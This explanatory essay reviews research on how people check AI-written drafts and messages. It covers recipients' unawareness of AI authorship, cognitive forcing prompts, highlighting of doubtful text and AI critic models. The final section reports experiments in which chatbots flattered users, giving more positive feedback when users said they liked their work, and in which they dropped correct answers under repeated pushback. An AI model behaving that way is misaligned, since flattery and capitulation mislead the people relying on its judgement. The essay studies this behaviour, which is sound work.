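Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar's experiments suggest that recipients seldom wonder whether AI wrote a message. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that 647 American adults read a message such as a thank-you email from a friend or a colleague's feedback on a project. The researchers told some that the sender had written it, others that AI had, and others that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about who wrote it, which is how people normally receive email.

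Participants judged the sender much more negatively when they knew that AI had written the message. Those who were told nothing about who wrote it judged the sender as favourably as those who knew that a person had. Participants told that it could be either gave judgments much closer to those of the human-written group than to those of the AI group. A second experiment with 654 people, seven months later, gave the same results, and people who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than others.

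So Martin will probably assume that Helen herself chose to write "Have a fantastic week!" only days after he told her about his father. Robertson and colleagues mention that a recipient may blame the AI system for a bad message instead of the sender, which would protect their relationship. But this can happen only if the recipient knows or suspects that AI was involved.

This is an inference, because neither Cardon and Coman nor Zhu and Molnar set out to study messages with the wrong tone. The participants were also judging hypothetical senders. An odd enough line might itself make a recipient suspect AI, and Molnar says the next step is to find out what triggers suspicion.

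Helen may also never learn of her mistake, because Martin is much less likely to tell her that her last line upset him than to ask about a wrong date. She would then have no reason to read the next draft's ending more carefully.

### How a study could score tone

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people, many of whom said they checked AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. A reviewer can check a date against a calendar but can't look up how the recipient will feel about a message's sign-off.

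Several very different replies to the same email can also be right. Zindulka and colleagues noticed that sensible answers ranged from a few words to elaborate, formal messages. Even professional editors don't always agree with researchers about what is wrong with a reply. When one editor sorted Robertson's email replies into the seven categories, she or he matched the researchers' own sorting 80% of the time. After the researchers tightened the criteria and revised the set, a second editor agreed with them only 71% of the time, or 82% excluding the over-positive replies and those tied to a culture.

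Tone is hard to judge partly because the standard depends on things only the sender knows and may struggle to put into words. In *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) watched eight people use AI to write difficult emails, such as requests for a raise or messages ending a collaboration. Some felt that a draft was wrong but couldn't say why. Others left out background that mattered. For example, one person told the AI that someone was a "best friend" without explaining their history. The participants cared about tone and spent eight to ten minutes per email on average, so they probably noticed more than most people would.

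But the disagreement has limits. Two people sorting replies into seven categories at random would agree only about 14% of the time, and Robertson's judges clearly thought that replies which clashed with the news were the worst. A study could therefore plant errors that nearly everyone recognises and leave out the borderline ones:

1. Write a briefing for each email that explains the sender's relationship with the recipient and anything relevant that has happened.
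2. Prepare two drafts with the same facts, one of which has a line that doesn't suit the briefing.
3. Ask a separate group of people to imagine receiving each draft, and keep only the pairs where almost all of them object to the same line.
4. Give other participants the briefing and one of the drafts to review, then check whether they remove or repair the line.

The researchers could measure false alarms by putting the same line in a situation where it is harmless. For example, half the participants would read that Martin's father had died, and the other half that Martin was about to go on holiday. Someone who deletes "Have a fantastic week!" in both situations just dislikes the phrase, while someone who deletes it only in the first has noticed the error. The researchers could then calculate sensitivity (d') as they would for wrong dates.

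Participants might also replace the line with something equally unsuitable, so someone would have to judge the edited messages. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows one way to do this. In the study, 198 people wrote emails, got feedback from an AI assistant and revised them. Another AI model then graded every draft from 0 to 5 against a published rubric from an English test, with no information about which version of the assistant had given the feedback or whether the draft was a first or final one. A grader of tone would also need the briefing, because a cheerful message to someone whose father has just died wouldn't lose marks under a standard rubric.

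Participants' satisfaction would be a poor substitute for such grades. In Naveed and Fain's research, people found the assistant with the most independent judgement less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly.

For more realistic material, researchers could use *EnronSR*, a collection of real emails from the energy company Enron. It pairs each email with one reply that a person wrote and one that AI generated. But it wouldn't show what the sender and recipient knew about each other from outside the emails.

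The timing of the briefing would matter too. A participant who reads about the death of Martin's father just before seeing the draft will have it in mind, whereas Helen heard about it days earlier and has dealt with other tenants since. Unless the researchers put time and other work between the briefing and the draft, they would probably overestimate how often people like Helen catch the error.

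## Attempts to make reviewers catch more

Researchers have tried to help reviewers catch more errors by making them stop and think before sending a draft, highlighting doubtful words, and having a second AI list the draft's faults. Welzel and Vincent (2026) report that interface changes have had some success in stopping people from accepting wrong AI suggestions, but often make the software less pleasant to use. Much of the research involved yes-or-no decisions rather than open-ended work such as writing.

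### Questions to answer before accepting a draft

A cognitive forcing function is a step that people can't skip and that is meant to make them think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) designed three of them for people who get advice from an AI. They suspected that people rarely think through each piece of advice and instead settle on a general rule about when to follow it, such as trusting an assistant with bookings. The forcing functions reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people often disliked the ones that worked best.

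De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tried a gentler version with text in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. In one of their two experiments, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short passages with the help of suggested solutions. People relied less on wrong suggestions when they were given only part of the reason for a suggestion and had to work out the rest. Readers can see spelling and grammar errors in the text itself, so the result may not carry over to factual errors such as a wrong date.

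The experiment closest to draft review is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026). They had 214 people review five pieces of AI writing: a library notice, a report on app reviews, a persuasive essay, a summary of council minutes and a news brief. Each piece came with the AI's plan for writing it, in four to six steps. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft.

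People read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were to use. They then answered their group's questions, rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. There were four groups:

- 60 people had no questions and just pressed "Proceed".
- 45 had to pick at least one step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it.
- 50 had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed.
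- 59 answered both sets of questions.

Everyone knew that good feedback could earn a bonus, so they probably looked harder for faults than they would at work.

### A report that played down the complaints

For the report on app reviews, participants played a researcher telling a product team what users thought of a note-taking app. In many of the reviews, users complained that notes didn't sync between devices, recurring reminders vanished on Android phones, and the app crashed when people opened shared files.

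The planted error was step 5 of the plan, "Emphasize commonly cited positives and prioritize general usability improvements". The draft therefore described "a largely positive user experience", praised the reminders and the syncing, and mentioned only "minor friction points" in a few reviews. A product team relying on the draft wouldn't learn that reminders were broken on Android. The draft reads well and quotes many happy users, so a reviewer has to go back to the user reviews to see what it leaves out.

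The assumptions prompt gave people a strong hint about this error. Anyone who picked step 5 saw two suggested assumptions, and one of them, that a balanced view of positives and negatives is more persuasive, nearly identified the error. In the council minutes task, the error was that the plan lacked a step for listing follow-up actions. The questions covered only the steps in the plan, so none of them could point to the missing one. Ghosh and colleagues don't break down each prompt's results by task, so we can't tell whether the hints account for most of the effect.

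The council summary also shows a weakness in the scoring. The transcript says only that a motion carried, but the draft adds that Councilmember Richardson introduced it and that it passed unanimously. The researchers scored feedback against the planted error, so someone who caught these inventions but not the missing actions would have counted as having missed the error.

### Which questions helped

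The people who named assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted it most often. Only these two groups differed significantly from each other in acceptance (p = 0.008).

The size of the gap follows roughly from the test statistic, 10.25, and the 285 judgements behind it. If p is the overall share of flawed work that the two groups accepted, then:

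gap ≈ 2 × √(10.25/285) × √(p(1 − p)) = 0.38 × √(p(1 − p))

This gives 19 percentage points if they accepted half of it, and 15 points if they accepted 20% or 80%. The test treats three judgements by the same person as independent, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests.

The group with no questions scored between the two groups that were given questions. The improvement from the assumptions prompt over no prompt was therefore smaller than the gap between those two groups, and it could be due to chance. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a real ten-point improvement more than half the time, so the prompt may well help even though this comparison doesn't show it.

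The people who named assumptions also raised the fewest false alarms about the sound drafts, and those given no questions raised the most, but these differences weren't significant. If the differences are real, the prompt made people better at telling good work from bad (a higher d') rather than just more suspicious.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how that could happen. Seven of them looked at the source material only after seeing the AI's plan and draft. Answering either kind of question often led people back to material they had overlooked. Naming an assumption may also be easier than imagining the effects of a changed plan. One interviewee complained that the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process".

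Ghosh and colleagues write that participants nevertheless found "what if" more helpful, but the ratings hardly support this, since they didn't differ significantly between the two prompts. Participants rated both prompts together as the most helpful, although the combination didn't significantly reduce their acceptance of flawed work. In the interviews, six people preferred naming assumptions and four preferred "what if". A firm choosing between such prompts should therefore count the errors its staff catch with each rather than ask which they prefer.

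### An adjusted model that points the other way

The paper also contains a statistical model that adjusts for people's thinking style, experience with AI and differences between tasks. Its result appears to contradict the main one. Feedback counted as accurate if the person identified the planted error, or reported no fault when there was none. The odds of accurate feedback were 0.45 times as high with the assumptions prompt as with no prompt (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75).

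| Questions | Rank for accuracy before adjustment | Adjusted accuracy, as published | Adjusted accuracy if right and wrong were swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The adjusted order is the exact reverse of the original one. The difference between tasks also reverses. Before adjustment, people gave less accurate feedback on flawed drafts than on sound ones, but in the model they did better on the flawed ones. Open-minded thinkers also do worse in the model, which would be surprising. Adjustment can shift figures a little, but it is very unlikely to reverse the results when everyone did the same five tasks and the researchers assigned the groups at random.

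Most likely, the outcome in the model was coded backwards, with wrong feedback as 1 and right feedback as 0. The appendix also describes the result as fewer incorrect judgements with the assumptions prompt, which makes sense only if the coding was backwards. But this is an inference, and it leaves two discrepancies unexplained. With the coding corrected, the model's estimate for the assumptions prompt is 25 points above its estimate for "what if", while the unadjusted test implies a gap of at most about 13. The paper also gives two p-values for the assumptions prompt compared with no prompt, 0.002 and 0.33. The second includes a correction for multiple comparisons, but that correction could raise 0.002 only to about 0.01.

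If the coding was backwards, the model strengthens the main finding, because the assumptions prompt would then be significantly better than no prompt, but if the coding was right, the prompt did harm. Until the researchers clarify which is true, the experiment is weak evidence that naming assumptions works better than asking "what if", and it doesn't establish that either is better than no prompt.

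Even a prompt that works might become less effective with repetition. Participants answered these questions five times, but Helen would see them with every email, and she could get used to clicking through them as easily as she could get used to an "Early Draft" label.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlights take less effort to use, because they show reviewers where to look without interrupting them. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested highlights on 30 programmers correcting code that an early OpenAI model had written. Each programmer had up to ten minutes for each of three short programs. One program had no highlights, and the other two each had a different kind.

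One kind marked the pieces of code that the model had been least likely to generate. A language model writes piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability, so software can easily show where it was low. But a low probability often means only that there were many good options. Helen's draft could have opened with "No problem at all!", "Of course!" or "That's fine". The model might have given each of these a low probability, although none is a factual error, and still have given the wrong date a high one.

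The other kind of highlighting marked the pieces of code that people were most likely to change. To find these, the researchers had other programmers correct the same code, then highlighted whatever at least four out of six had changed.

| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability code | Code that others changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the corrected code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
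| Share of highlighted pieces changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Share of other pieces changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

The differences in tests passed could easily be due to chance. Programmers were significantly faster with the second kind of highlight than with the first. They were also 40 seconds faster with it than with no highlights, but that difference was not quite significant. They ran out of time less often with the second kind (44% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two conditions), so they may have passed more tests partly because they finished more often.

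The useful highlights changed what people edited. Programmers changed 65% of those pieces when they were highlighted and 47% when they weren't. For low-probability pieces, the figures were 26% and 23%. Much of the low-probability code was correct, and one programmer dismissed those highlights as "noise".

However, the useful highlights were close to an answer key, because other people had already solved the same problems. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that software could learn from records of many people's edits instead. In email, many of those edits would be to greetings and sign-offs, so the highlights might mostly mark matters of taste. To mark "Wednesday 14 October" because the date is wrong, the assistant would have to check it against Helen's calendar, and it could then correct the date instead of highlighting it.

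Highlights have also helped people reading prose. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had people research products with an AI search tool that was sometimes wrong. People spotted the errors substantially more often when the doubtful information was colour-coded. This task is closer to catching Helen's wrong date than checking code is, but highlighting still requires software that can tell which facts are doubtful.

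### Trusting whatever the checker leaves unmarked

Highlights can also do harm, because readers may assume that anything without one is fine. Galletta, Durcikova and colleagues showed this in *Does Spell-Checking Software Need a Warning Label?* (2005), in which students proofread a business letter with Microsoft Word's spelling and grammar checks on or off. The software flagged some errors, missed others, and flagged some correct phrases.

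Students with high verbal test scores did much better than those with lower scores when the checks were off, but most of that advantage disappeared when the checks were on. The high scorers left in errors that the software hadn't marked and changed correct phrases that it had marked.

The highlights don't seem to have made programmers neglect the rest of the code. Programmers who saw useful highlights changed 13% of the unmarked pieces, and the published averages imply that programmers without highlights changed about 13% of those same pieces. Programmers without highlights changed 21% of all pieces, but that figure includes the pieces most in need of changing.

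A checker may not help a good reviewer if she neglects the text it doesn't flag. Suppose Helen would catch 70% of errors alone, and a checker flags 60% of them. If she corrects everything it flags and reads the rest as carefully as before, she will catch 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88%. If she corrects only the flagged errors, she will catch 60%, fewer than she would alone. To break even, she has to catch a quarter of the unflagged errors.

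The physicians in the simulation caught about a third of the errors, so the same checker would help them even if they looked only at what it flagged. But both calculations assume that the checker is as likely to flag errors that are hard to spot as easy ones. A spell-checker flags none of the three faults in Helen's draft, so if it makes her less careful, it can only reduce the number she catches.

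### A second AI that lists the faults

A language model can look for a much wider range of faults than a spell-checker. In 2022, OpenAI tested models that wrote criticisms of summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, reports that people who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, did the same for computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. So they mainly helped by weeding out the critic's false reports rather than by finding errors themselves.

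Both experiments used models that are now old, and current ones should find more errors. But a critic's list can be long and partly wrong. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, the systems that found more errors also tended to make more comments. At Stanford, more than half of the error labels a language model gave to drafts were ones a physician hadn't given, and the model flagged style too often. A busy reader might stop reading such a list before reaching an important complaint.

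No human reviewer received the list in either test, so the results can't show how many more errors a person would catch with it or how long it would take to work through.

How much a critic could help Helen would depend on the information it had. Given Martin's email, it could point out that the draft doesn't answer the question about his sister, though it might miss this, since all the systems in Litvak's test overlooked some deleted passages. It couldn't detect the wrong date without her calendar, and it would have no information about Martin's father without a record of her phone call with Martin. For the date, a link from the draft to the calendar entry might be more useful than a critic, since Helen could quickly check it herself. Welzel and Vincent list clickable sources among the aids that have had some success.

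### Asking the AI "is this fine?"

People can also ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a draft. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, so they might approve a bad draft. Naveed and Fain's experiment covered both flattery and email, but it doesn't show whether chatbots approve bad drafts.

The researchers instructed the AI that commented on people's emails to be objective, mildly flattering or very flattering, or gave it no instructions about its manner. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

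This is only mildly reassuring. The emails improved by an average of 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and the confidence intervals for the differences between groups extend to about 0.2 points, so flattery could still have prevented a good part of the improvement. More importantly, nobody planted errors in the emails, and the participants had written the first drafts themselves and were asking how to improve them, not whether to send them.

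Naveed and Fain also tested the AI without human participants, and the results give more reason for concern. They asked it for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work, with and without a remark about the user's opinion. Another model then judged which feedback was more positive. If the remark made no difference, that model would rate the feedback given with the remark as more positive about half the time, excluding ties.

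| The user's remark | Feedback more positive with the remark: no special instructions | Instructed to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the work | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

More positive feedback can still mention every fault, so these figures don't show that the AI left any out. But they suggest that Helen shouldn't tell a chatbot she likes the draft before asking what is wrong with it.

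Helen could also talk a chatbot out of a correct objection. When a simulated user argued repeatedly for wrong answers to factual questions, the AI without special instructions ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the objective version. If a chatbot flags the 14th as a possible error and then agrees with Helen after she insists on it, that agreement is weak evidence that the date is right.
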